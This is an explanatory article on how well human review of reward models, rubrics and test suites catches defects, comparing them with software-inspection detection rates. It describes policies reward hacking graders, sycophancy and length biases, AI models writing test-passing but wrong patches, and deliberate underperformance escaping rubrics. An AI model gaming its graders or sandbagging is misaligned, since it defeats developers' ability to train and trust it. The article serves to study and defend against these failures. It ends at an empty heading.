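# How many defects human review of a reward model can be expected to catch before deployment

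## Reward models, their defects and what a detection rate measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. AI developers use one to train a system to produce something that people recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a clear summary. They collect human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Training can therefore turn an error in the reward model into a recurring error in the system's outputs.

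People can review a reward model before anyone relies on it, much as programmers review one another's code. Since the 1970s, software engineers have counted the defects that code reviews find and miss, and the detection rate is the share found. Applying this measure to reward models takes some care because most of a reward model is not code, and nobody knows how many defects it had to begin with.

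### From comparisons to a trained policy

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which a language model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person, or another model, picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the comparison set for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-step recipe became standard, at 33,000 prompts. Each choice is an opinion, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labellers work under time pressure, sometimes with ambiguous instructions, and may favour a confident answer even when it is wrong.

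Engineers then fit a scorer to the choices. They usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the reward *r*. The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to the choices. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose the first response scores 2.0 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives about 0.82, so the scorer predicts an 82% chance that a judge would pick the first. The penalty during fitting is the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge picked the first response, the penalty is 0.20. If the judge picked the second, it is 1.70, and the fitting procedure pushes the first score down and the second up. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to both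 changes nothing. A reviewer therefore can't show an error from a lone score of 2.0 and needs a pair of responses to compare.

In the last step the engineers train the policy, which is the name for the model that is to obtain high reward. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most recipes also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

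$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here the KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the original model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A large β limits how far a policy can exploit a defect but does not remove the defect. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy obtains high reward by exploiting a defect instead of doing the task.

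### Test suites and rubrics as graders

Learned reward models now share the scoring with other mechanisms. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training, the phase that follows a model's initial training on raw text. According to NVIDIA's report on that model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the training system routes each sample to a matching verifier or reward model. For competitive programming, it compiles the policy's C++ code, runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. In one later stage, a second language model checks the answers for mathematics and science.

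Many questions have neither a test suite nor a single right answer. For these, developers can write a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt and have a model check the response against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed this as an alternative to training on preferences. In the version described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), each item has a weight, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for giving the dose and −2 for recommending an unproven remedy. A response that names the drug but omits the dose earns 5 points, plus 2 for avoiding the remedy, out of a possible 10, so its reward is 0.7.

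The word grader covers reward models, test suites and rubrics. Each determines what the policy learns, and people can review each. A reviewer can read a test suite or a rubric line by line. Nobody can read eight billion numerical weights that way, so the reviewer of a reward model reads the instructions to labellers, the comparisons, the code that prepares the inputs, and the scores that the model gives to selected pairs of responses.

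### Four classes of defect

A defect is a feature of a grader that makes it give worse behaviour a higher score than better behaviour, or reject correct work. Who can find a defect depends a lot on where it is.

Errors in grader code and configuration are ordinary software bugs. For example, if a configuration file points an exam grader at last year's answer key, the grader marks correct answers to every revised question as wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, lists bugs that let bad work through, including a mathematics checker that takes the first number in a response as the answer and a code checker that treats printed text as proof that a program works. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports a bug with an incidence of 2.5% in which the grader itself applied the reference fix, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done. A programmer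 who reads the grader has a fair chance of finding such bugs, and past results from code inspection apply most directly to them.

A grader can also run exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing, because requirements in its tests or rubric are wrong or missing. For example, a rubric for summaries of medicine leaflets might give points for stating the dose and the side effects but have no item on whether the dose is correct. A summary with a dangerous dose could then get full marks. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a milder version of this after training a model on medical and science rubrics. Strong AI judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges that worked without it preferred the original model. Completeness had increased, but factual correctness and conciseness had decreased. Finding a missing requirement is harder than finding a bug, because the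 reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page.

The model that applies a rubric is a learned scorer, and it can misjudge a response even when the rubric is sound. For instance, it may give credit for an item that has two conditions when the response meets only one. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure and distinguish it from bad rubric design.

Some of these defects are known surface biases, such as preferences for length, for certain formatting or for agreement with the user. For example, a reward model might score an answer about how long to boil an egg higher if it adds three paragraphs of irrelevant history. Researchers have documented such biases often enough that a reviewer can work from a list, but the biases persist. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, and still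 found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy. When a correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one, after their makers had curated the training data against verbosity. A reviewer can therefore use the list to decide what to test, but it gives little indication of what the tests will find.

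The remaining class consists of unlisted correlations, which are accidents of the training data that nobody has thought to check and that matter only once a policy exploits them. Suppose one careful team wrote most of the good answers on tax law and happened to end every answer with the date. The reward model learns to give a small bonus to answers that end with a date. Ordinary answers almost never do, so the bonus rarely applies until a policy in training happens to produce a dated answer, is rewarded for it, and starts adding the date to every answer, correct or not.

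*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives a clear laboratory example. An agent in a small grid world earned a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The learned reward closely matched the true one on the training data, but it followed a different rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere, and 1 otherwise. When the researchers removed the block by hand, the learned reward was close to 1 even though the agent had achieved nothing. Policies trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a changed world with two goals. The defect would have shown in the agent's behaviour only in a world where the agent could destroy the goals, and its effect there would have been disastrous.

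Language reward models have similarly unexpected defects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ran an automated search on a leading open reward model and found that it often gave a response a higher score when the words had triple spaces between them. The effect varied with the topic of the prompt, which makes it easy to miss in a small sample. Reviewers would probably not have thought to put triple spacing on a checklist beforehand.

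### What a detection rate counts

The detection rate of a review is the number of defects the review found divided by all the defects present at the time. The definition dates to Fagan's 1976 IBM paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which called it error detection efficiency. An escaped defect is one that was present during the review but was found only later. A false alarm is a flag on something that is not a defect. The detection rate does not count false alarms, so a reviewer who flagged everything would score 100%, and the rate means little without the number of false alarms.

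The measure is useful because it lets a team estimate how many errors an inspection missed. If a team knows from experience that its inspections catch half of all errors, and an inspection finds 10 in a module, then by Fagan's reasoning about 10 remain. If its inspections catch 80%, finding 10 would mean that two or three remain.

The detection rate depends on its denominator, the total number of defects, which is never known. According to course slides on software quality from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), people only know about the defects that somebody has found, so the known total grows as they find more. In an invented example, a review of a reward model raised 15 flags, of which 12 were real defects and 3 were false alarms.

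| Point in time | Further defects found | Defects known in all | Detection rate of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the review | – | 12 | 12/12 = 100% |
| End of policy training | 4 | 16 | 12/16 = 75% |
| Six months after release | 8 | 24 | 12/24 = 50% |
| After a later automated search | 6 | 30 | 12/30 = 40% |

All 18 defects discovered later were escaped defects, present from the start. The reviewers did the same work in every row. If their 12 findings are genuine, a detection rate computed from known defects is an upper bound on the true rate, and it falls as people find more of the defects that the reviewers missed.

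Published detection rates count only the defects found by some cutoff. Fagan reports 82% for one business program, based on 38 errors per thousand statements found at inspection, 8 in unit testing and none in acceptance testing or six months of use. If another 10 per thousand had remained undiscovered, the true rate would have been 68%. In *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, Jones (2011) measures all the checks before release together and stops counting defects 90 days after release. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group stops after 30 days and, as Jones notes, gets higher rates for that reason. Jones also warns that the count can be muddled by entries such as invalid reports and bad fixes, which are new defects that programmers introduce while repairing old ones. A bad fix made after the review does not belong in the review's denominator, because reviewers could not have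 found it.

The number of defects found in a grader depends heavily on who is searching. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had AI models attack the test suites of 49 programming tasks by writing patches that passed the tests yet behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three runs, and on 35 different tasks across the three. If human reviewers had earlier spotted 10 of the first 11, their detection rate would have been 91% by the first count, and at most 29% once the 35 were known.

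The number also depends on how a defect is defined. In an average run of the stronger attacker, 58% of Rajan's tasks count as defective, but only about 22% do if the wrong behaviour has to appear on an input that the task description mentions. Fagan could define an error as a departure from specified or expected results. Reward models have no such specification, which is why developers train them. Wang and colleagues instead use a strong language model as a judge. They build counterfactual pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. They count the attribute as a bias if the reward model on average scores the response with it higher while the language model prefers the response without it.

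Even then, it is unclear what counts as one defect. The search by Wang and colleagues found a preference for unsourced quotations from officials, and a follow-up test showed a significant preference for invented detail in general. These could be one defect or two, or a dozen if someone counts each topic separately. This question hardly arises for a parser bug, but for learned biases the answer can change a detection rate by a large factor, so any report of a rate has to state what counted as one defect.

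### Review before training and review before release

Reviewers can examine a grader at two points, and the detection rates from the two are not comparable. Before policy training, they have the grader, its data and perhaps some outputs of the untrained policy, so they have to guess which defects a policy will exploit when it is optimised against the grader. Michaud and colleagues want graders checked before training, and certainly before deployment. Wang and colleagues argue that developers who find a bias before optimising against it can fix it sooner. Early repair is also cheaper. Fagan estimated that correcting a programming error early costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as correcting it late, and a late repair to a grader may mean training the policy again.

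Before release, reviewers can also examine the trained policy's high-scoring outputs for signs of the defects it exploited. Training can make defects much more visible. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with a weak grading model, a panel of stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited rubric items early in training and 65% later on. With a strong grading model, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. After training, unlisted correlations that no reader could have identified beforehand may appear throughout the output.

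The reward curve gives reviewers little help in finding defects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on training with automatically checked rewards, shows that average reward can rise while performance on the intended task declines. It also shows that even the complete training record does not help detect wrong responses that the checker accepted. Before release, reviewers need evidence from outside the grader, and in practice they get it by reading what the policy wrote.

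Whether a defect counts as an escape also depends on the moment chosen. In the invented example, the 4 defects that surfaced during policy training escaped the first review, but they never reached users if the team repaired them. Of the 30 defects eventually known, the review before training caught 12, or 40%, and the team had caught 16 in total, or 53%, by release.

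## Detection rates measured in code inspection

Published detection rates for software inspections range from 8.5% to 92.7%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between reviewers and between programs, but much of it arises because studies use "detection rate" to mean different things. A team about to review its first reward model has no past results and has to rely on a published rate, so it needs to know which figures come from similar work.

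### Fagan's inspection procedure

Many of the figures come from the method Fagan introduced at IBM or its descendants. A team of about four people reads a finished piece of work in a fixed series of steps. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the meeting and keeps the records. The other members are the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. The steps are as follows.

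1. In the overview, the team hears an explanation of the work as a whole.
2. In preparation, each member studies the material alone, along with a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found and a list of clues to them.
3. In the inspection meeting, one member paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When somebody sees an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading goes on. Nobody discusses how to fix it.
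4. In rework, the author repairs the errors.
5. In follow-up, the moderator checks that the author has resolved every one. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan's projects held one such inspection when the detailed design was complete and another when the code first compiled cleanly, before anyone tested it.

A team can follow this procedure for the readable parts of a grader, such as its code, its rubric and the instructions to labellers. The paraphrasing step has no equivalent for a learned scorer, which has no branches to read aloud. Preparation is weaker the first time because the ranking of error types comes from earlier inspections. Fagan advised teams without such a ranking to inspect a representative sample first, sort the errors by type and cause, and use the results to write guidance for later inspections.

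### The 82% and the 57%

Fagan's 82% detection rate covers design and code inspection together, for a single COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna. People often misquote it as IBM's rate for code inspection. The number of errors known after six months of use is also unclear. Fagan's table gives errors per thousand statements, which implies about 200 in all, but *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) treats the same figures as a raw count of 46.

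Fagan gives a lower figure for systems programming (software such as operating systems). In one case, the two inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development, a total that excludes errors customers found later.

A rough calculation shows how much the pooling matters. Suppose each inspection catches the same share of the errors present. Errors made during design can be caught at either inspection, but errors made during coding can be caught only at the second. If every error came from design, each inspection would need to catch only 42% for the two together to catch two thirds. If every error came from coding, the code inspection would need to catch 67%. The same calculation for the Aetna program gives a rate between 58% and 82% for a single inspection.

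The 57% is an average over five sources. Briand and colleagues collected published rates and used them in a simulation to create a benchmark against which a company could judge its own inspections. For code inspection, they used a minimum of 19%, a most likely value of 57% and a maximum of 70%. The five sources behind the average include a Hewlett-Packard division where inspections typically found 60% to 70% of defects, a real-time system of about 700,000 lines where code inspections found 64%, and an IBM laboratory that reported 60% for source code.

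The 57% that some people cite as the average detection rate is the peak of a triangular distribution that Briand and colleagues assumed. The mean of that distribution is 49%. Its minimum of 19% comes from a sales and inventory system at Hewlett-Packard and has a narrower denominator, which includes only defects that testing could also have found.

Most of the other industrial rates in their collection lie between 50% and 90%, the range people commonly quote for inspection, but they are based on different kinds of count. Two projects that inspected without trained moderators still found over half of their defects. At a maker of heart pacemakers, inspections removed 70% to 90% of the faults detected during development. For a program of 6,271 lines at IBM in the United Kingdom, they accounted for 93% of defects over the life of the product. IBM's laboratory in Rochester reported 88% for specifications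 of modules and interfaces, but only 60% for source code. The middle of the range, 70%, is probably too optimistic an estimate for one reading of some code.

### The average in Wagner's survey

*A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) collected published rates for inspections and reviews of all kinds and found a much lower average, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. The 8.5% and 92.7% at the start of this section are the lowest and highest rates in that collection.

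The average depends heavily on how Wagner entered the data. Sixteen of the roughly 36 values come from a single experiment, which contributed one value for each combination of four reading methods and four bands of reading time. Those 16 values range from 8.5% to 20.9%, and without them the mean rises to roughly 44%. The highest value, 92.7%, is the sum of two rounds of inspection of the space shuttle's software, which found 85.4% of all defects and then a further 7.3%.

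In the shorter conference version, *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006), Wagner explains that every value received equal weight because many of the underlying papers did not report sample sizes. An average over thousands of defects in a company's records could therefore count as much as one student experiment. Wagner intended the results as rules of thumb for a cost model, and the 34% should be treated as no more than that.

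### One reader, one team and a whole process

In this literature, "detection rate" can mean the share of defects found by one reader, by a team, or by the whole process. Suppose a rubric contains 20 defects. One reader finds 8 of them, or 40%. A second reader also finds 8, but 4 of these are the same, so the two together have found 12, or 60%. A trial training run then exposes 4 more, which brings the total for the whole process to 16, or 80%, and a company could truthfully publish any of the three figures.

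Wagner cites a mean detection rate of 52% for single readers, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The survey also cites two sets of experiments by Biffl and colleagues, in which one complete inspection had mean rates of 45% and 46%. When the same researchers had the material inspected a second time, the rate fell to 37% in one case and 21% in the other. One likely reason is that the first inspection had already caught the easy defects. The single-reader and team figures come from different documents and different people, so they do not show that one reader does better than a team.

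Whole processes have higher detection rates than single checks because later checks catch some of the defects that earlier ones missed. Wagner cites Jones's estimate that a professionally staffed testing group can find over 35% of defects at each stage and over 80% across all its stages. The two figures are consistent, since four stages that each catch 35% of the remaining defects would leave about 18% undiscovered. Reports that good organisations remove over 80% of their defects therefore do not imply that any single check does.

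Some inspection records don't include a detection rate. *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment* (Shull, Feldman and colleagues, 2007) assembled data on 1,334 inspections at NASA, in which inspectors reported 6,110 defects, or about 4.6 per inspection. The data did not yet include the defects that inspectors missed, so the share they caught was unknown. A team that logs only its reviewers' findings won't be able to calculate its detection rate either.

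### Laboratory experiments and industrial records

In a laboratory experiment, the researchers know the defects beforehand, so the denominator of the detection rate is fixed. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987), 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in four small programs, using code reading and two forms of testing. The code readers used stepwise abstraction, writing down what each small piece of code did, combining these notes into a description of the whole program, and comparing that description with the specification.

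Wagner lists six mean rates for code reading from this work, between 36% and 59%. The standard deviations are 20 to 28 percentage points, so where the mean is near 50%, some readers found a quarter of the faults and others found three quarters.

The rate also depended on the type of fault. By Wagner's figures, converted back into detection rates, code readers found 71% of faults in computations and 65% in initialisation, but only 43% in control flow and 21% in the handling of data. They found 47% of faults in the interfaces between parts of a program, compared with 31% for testing from the specification and 25% for testing based on the structure of the code. The interface result is encouraging for graders, because many of their bugs sit at an interface, such as the point where a script extracts the final answer from a response. However, it comes from one experiment, and Wagner warns against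 generalising from it.

It is less clear whether code reading finds more defects than testing. In the NASA experiment described in *A comparison of software verification techniques*, code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost, and structural testing did worst. When researchers later ran a related experiment eight times with students at several sites, both forms of testing found more defects than code reading did. In an earlier experiment by Myers, 59 highly experienced professionals tested and inspected a program, and the inspections found only 38% of the defects on average, according to Briand and colleagues.

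Experienced people in experiments tend to find between a third and three fifths of the defects, while companies that inspect code mostly report finding 60% to 70%. Part of this difference may be real. Industrial inspectors know the product, often have its designer in the room, and may have a trained moderator and years of error statistics. Experimental subjects are often students who have never seen the program before.

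The denominator probably accounts for more of it, because a company cannot count the defects that nobody has found. If an inspection catches a share *p* of all defects, and later testing and use reveal a share *t* of the rest, the company will record

$$\text{recorded rate} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,t}$$

Suppose an inspection catches 45% of defects, as in the experiments by Biffl and colleagues, and later testing finds half of the rest, which is close to the mean for testing in Wagner's survey. The recorded rate is then 62%, because defects that both miss are not counted, and it would be higher if testing found fewer. This effect could account for nearly the whole gap between laboratory and industry rates without any difference in the inspectors' skill.

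Minor defects can push the recorded rate up further. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, reports an average of 4.2 major and 13.0 minor defects per inspection at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with problems of clarity among the most common. An unclear sentence in a design document counts as a defect found if an inspector notices it, but tests are unlikely to reveal the ones inspectors miss, so those are probably left out of the total used to calculate the rate. A team reviewing a reward model can avoid this distortion by calculating its rate only from defects that change how the model ranks responses and listing unclear comments separately.

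Publication bias also makes the industrial detection rates too high. Briand and colleagues point out that organisations with encouraging results are the most likely to publish them and to have collected enough data. They tested their cost benchmark against this bias and judged it robust within limits, but they left open how strong the bias is.

### What predicts how much an inspection finds

The most careful evidence comes from a project at the telephone-equipment maker Lucent, where professional developers were building a compiler of more than 55,000 new lines of C++. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) analysed 88 code inspections held over 18 months. The researchers had assigned reviewers at random from a regular pool of 11 people and varied the team size, the number of sessions, and whether the code's author repaired the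 defects between sessions.

The size of the code unit, its function within the compiler, and the presence of two particular reviewers all had statistically significant effects on the number of defects found, but none of the three structural choices did. The table gives each factor's sum of squares, which measures how much of the variation in defects the factor accounts for.

| Factor | Sum of squares | Share of total |
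|---|---|---|
| Team size, sessions and repair together | 7.8 | 2% |
| Size of the code unit | 59.6 | 16% |
| Function of the code unit | 43.8 | 12% |
| Presence of reviewer B | 32.6 | 9% |
| Presence of reviewer F | 34.7 | 9% |
| Unexplained | 192.1 | 52% |

The two reviewers together account for more than eight times as much variation as all three structural choices. This may slightly overstate their importance, because Porter and colleagues picked them from 11 reviewers by a statistical search for those who mattered most. The effect of a unit's function is also hard to separate from the effect of its author, since most parts of the compiler had a single author.

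A more important limitation is that the study counted only the defects reviewers found, and the total number was unknown. Larger units presumably contained more defects, so the effect of size is weak evidence about the share that reviewers caught. The effect of the two reviewers is easier to interpret because they were assigned units at random. They seem to have been better at finding defects, which fits the wide variation between readers in the laboratory results.

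Reviewers who raised many issues were not necessarily good reviewers. In the study by Porter and colleagues, some reviewers raised many issues, most of which the team dropped at the meeting, and others mainly raised matters of style and maintenance. The number of true defects per inspection also fell after the first three months of the project, while the number of issues raised did not.

For a developer of reward models, the choice of reviewers probably deserves more attention than the format of the meeting. A detection rate measured with one set of people on one grader is also weak evidence about how other people would do on another grader. Nobody has yet repeated this analysis on graders, where reviewers could differ even more, because finding an unstated requirement depends heavily on what the reader knows about the subject.

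### Whether informal code review does as well

Few programmers now hold Fagan's meetings. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, describes a workflow in which a developer submits a change through an online tool, one or more colleagues comment on it, the developer revises it, and a reviewer approves it for merging. The review usually has no moderator, assigned roles or paraphrasing. Teams also use it for other purposes, such as spreading knowledge of the code. A company that reviews its grader code most likely does it this way.

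Yang and colleagues, who surveyed 327 studies of code review, cite a finding that commits merged without review are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. This would mean that review stops about half of the changes that would have introduced a defect, but only if the two groups were otherwise alike, which is unlikely. Developers may skip review when they are in a hurry, for instance, and hurried changes would contain more errors anyway. The comparison also counts commits rather than defects, and a commit can contain several defects.

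Researchers have also tested whether software that received more thorough review had fewer defects after release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeats an influential study of this question, first on the original data from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and then on data from Google's Chrome browser. Its measures of review include the number of reviewers, the length of the discussion, the number of rushed reviews, and the number of changes approved only by their author.

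These measures explained very little. Statistical models without them fitted the number of post-release defects at least as well as models with them. The effect of any one review measure changed from release to release and depended on which other variables were in the model. The strongest predictors were the number of earlier defects in a component, its size, and measures of who had written it. A further analysis of how the variables depended on one another found only indirect links from the review measures to later defects. For example, changes without any discussion tended to occur in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more.

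The reviews may still have caught defects. Chrome requires a review of every change, so the study compares components with more and less review activity and has almost no unreviewed code as a baseline. Troublesome components may also attract more reviewers, which would hide a benefit. But the result is evidence against using participation to measure detection, so two approvals and a long comment thread on a change to a grader are poor evidence that its defects are gone.

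In an older comparison at IBM, Fagan compared formally inspected code with code reviewed in walk-throughs, which are meetings led by the code's author, without a trained moderator or an error checklist. The inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in equivalent later testing. If both samples started with equally many errors and the inspections caught 60%, the walk-throughs would have caught about 35%. This is a single comparison by the inventor of formal inspection, so it can only suggest the size of the gap.

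Most of this evidence does not measure a detection rate, and none of it shows that informal review detects defects at the rate formal inspection does. A team that reviews only through pull request comments has no good reason to claim a 60% detection rate until someone measures the rate for informal review on planted or otherwise known defects.

### A starting rate for a reward model

The table sorts the published rates by what people counted. Ranges show the spread between studies and are not confidence intervals.

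| Type of study | Detection rate | Denominator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, laboratory | 36% to 59% | Faults known beforehand | Basili and Selby: 74 people, four small programs; one further mean of 52% in Wagner |
| One inspection, laboratory | 38% to 46% | Defects known beforehand | Myers: 59 professionals; two sets of experiments by Biffl and colleagues |
| One code inspection, industry | Mostly 60% to 70% | Defects known after testing or later | About five organisations in Briand and colleagues |
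| Several inspections together, industry | 67% to 93% | Defects known after development or use | Four projects, including Aetna and the space shuttle |
| All published rates pooled | Mean 34%, median 30% | Mixed | Wagner: about 36 values, 16 from one experiment |
| Informal modern code review | Not measured | None | Krutauz and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |

The second row, one inspection in a laboratory, is the fairest comparison for a first review of a reward model. The subjects in those experiments inspected unfamiliar material once, without statistics from earlier inspections of it, much as the first reviewers of a reward model do. The researchers also knew the defects in advance, so weak later checks could not inflate the detection rate. The industrial rows describe organisations with established inspection programmes, and their denominators leave out defects that nobody ever found.

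A reasonable starting rate is therefore about 45%, though 40% is equally defensible. This rate applies to defects most like those in the experiments, namely errors in grader code and configuration that a competent programmer could recognise from a clear statement of what the grader should do. Wrong or missing requirements, surface biases and unlisted correlations need lower rates, because the experimental subjects had a specification to check the code against and the reviewer of a reward model usually does not.

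## Choosing what the reviewers read

The 45% starting rate comes from people reading the code that runs. Reviewers of a reward model have to read substitutes for its weights instead, and each substitute reveals only some classes of defect.

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues tried to examine learned rewards more directly by drawing saliency maps, which show the parts of an input that most affect the output. For a reward learned on the Atari game Breakout, the map highlighted the ball. For Seaquest, it highlighted the score display, and when the researchers removed the display, the learned reward became far noisier. Saliency maps don't show what rule a reward follows, so the researchers used them to form hypotheses, which they tested with hand-made inputs.

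A newer method, the sparse autoencoder, represents a network's internal state as a few active features out of a large set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with too many features for people to interpret by hand (the numbering runs past 60,000). GPT-4o wrote the descriptions instead, so anyone who reviews the reward model through its features is relying on another model's descriptions of them.

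### Grader code, configuration and rubrics

Reviewers can read all of a test suite as code, but with a learned reward model they can read only the code around the model, such as the script that joins the prompt to the response. Suppose the configuration cuts off inputs after 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The reward model then never receives the end of a long answer, so a dangerous dose in the last paragraph doesn't lower the policy's reward. A programmer who knows how long the answers are can spot this, but reading the script would not show that the model also gives a bonus for confident phrasing.

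The hardest defects to notice in a rubric are missing items. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) identifies one cause. Many methods derive a rubric's criteria from sample responses, which ties the criteria to whatever those responses happened to contain. If none of the samples invents a citation, for example, the rubric may have no item on invented citations.

Some requirements don't fit into a rubric that scores one response at a time. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution, a document on how the model should behave, into rubric items. The researchers left out deliberate underperformance because nobody can establish it from a single response without knowing what the model can do. A reviewer could check that rubric line by line, find every item sound, and approve a grader that never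 penalises a policy for deliberately underperforming.

A good benchmark score doesn't show that a rubric is sound. When Liu and Wang trained their rubric generator with reinforcement learning, its accuracy at predicting preferences rose while the fidelity of its rubrics fell. Reading a rubric also doesn't reveal biases in the model that applies it.

### Preference data

The comparisons used for training show what labellers rewarded, which may differ from what the developer wanted. Patterns in what labellers rewarded are hard to see one comparison at a time. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for them across a whole dataset. For each pair of responses, the tool computes the difference between numerical summaries of the two texts, and a sparse autoencoder reduces that difference to about four active features out of 32. A language model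 describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

On LMArena, where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to penalise refusals, including proper ones. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety on a benchmark by 37% without reducing general performance. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Few reviewers would have put sustainability on a checklist, so counting features over a whole dataset can expose some correlations that a checklist would miss.

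Reviewing the readable features won't expose every defect. In predicting the labellers' choices, these features achieved, on average, 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. The other third comes from patterns the features do not capture.

Preference data also provide no evidence about anything that never varies between the two responses. If every response in a dataset is polite, the comparisons don't show how the reward model will score rudeness, but it will still give rude answers a score.

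That score depends partly on which language model the reward model started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with the same data and settings, starting some from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They then used the models to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships.

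With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models, which were built on different families of starting models, narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A reviewer who read all 77,000 comparisons would find nothing in them to explain the gap, because both models learned from the same ones. Ranking "Freedom" above "Love" is hardly a defect, but a reward model could inherit a defect from its starting model in the same way.

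### Scored response pairs

Scores show what the reward model does, which its code and training data cannot. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, combined the two kinds of evidence. They took 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features. Two were intended values (helpfulness and harmlessness), and the other 17 were traits the reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence. They then fitted the scores of an open reward model to the labels:

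$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau x_\tau + \varepsilon$$

Here *x*_τ is 1 if the response has feature τ and 0 if not, α_i accounts for the effect of the prompt, and β_τ is the number of points the feature adds to the score. They ran the same regression on an earlier version of the reward model that had not been trained on this dataset. Between the two versions, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so the model had learned the intended value. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquence still raised the score.

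The trained model ranked 26% of the pairs the opposite way from the human labellers. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the humans and training reversed the ranking. The disagreements are natural candidates for review, but there are about 42,000 of them, and many are probably not defects. Where GPT-4 Turbo saw a difference between the responses, it agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked as the humans did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both versions ranked the opposite way. Some of the human labels in the second group may be mistakes, although two language models can also make the same error.

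In a more direct test, Revel and colleagues had a small model change the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a text sounded had a statistically significant effect, raising the odds of a new error by 12% to 13%.

Pairs like these work well for surface biases, because the reviewer knows which attribute to vary. They work much less well for correlations that nobody has listed. SEAL has no systematic way to find unwanted features that are not on its list, and some of its labels changed when a different language model assigned them. The token search by Christian and colleagues needs no list, but its exhaustive form covers only very short answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's automated search found a preference for triple spaces, which reviewers would see only if some pair happened to vary the spacing.

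### Explanations of the scores

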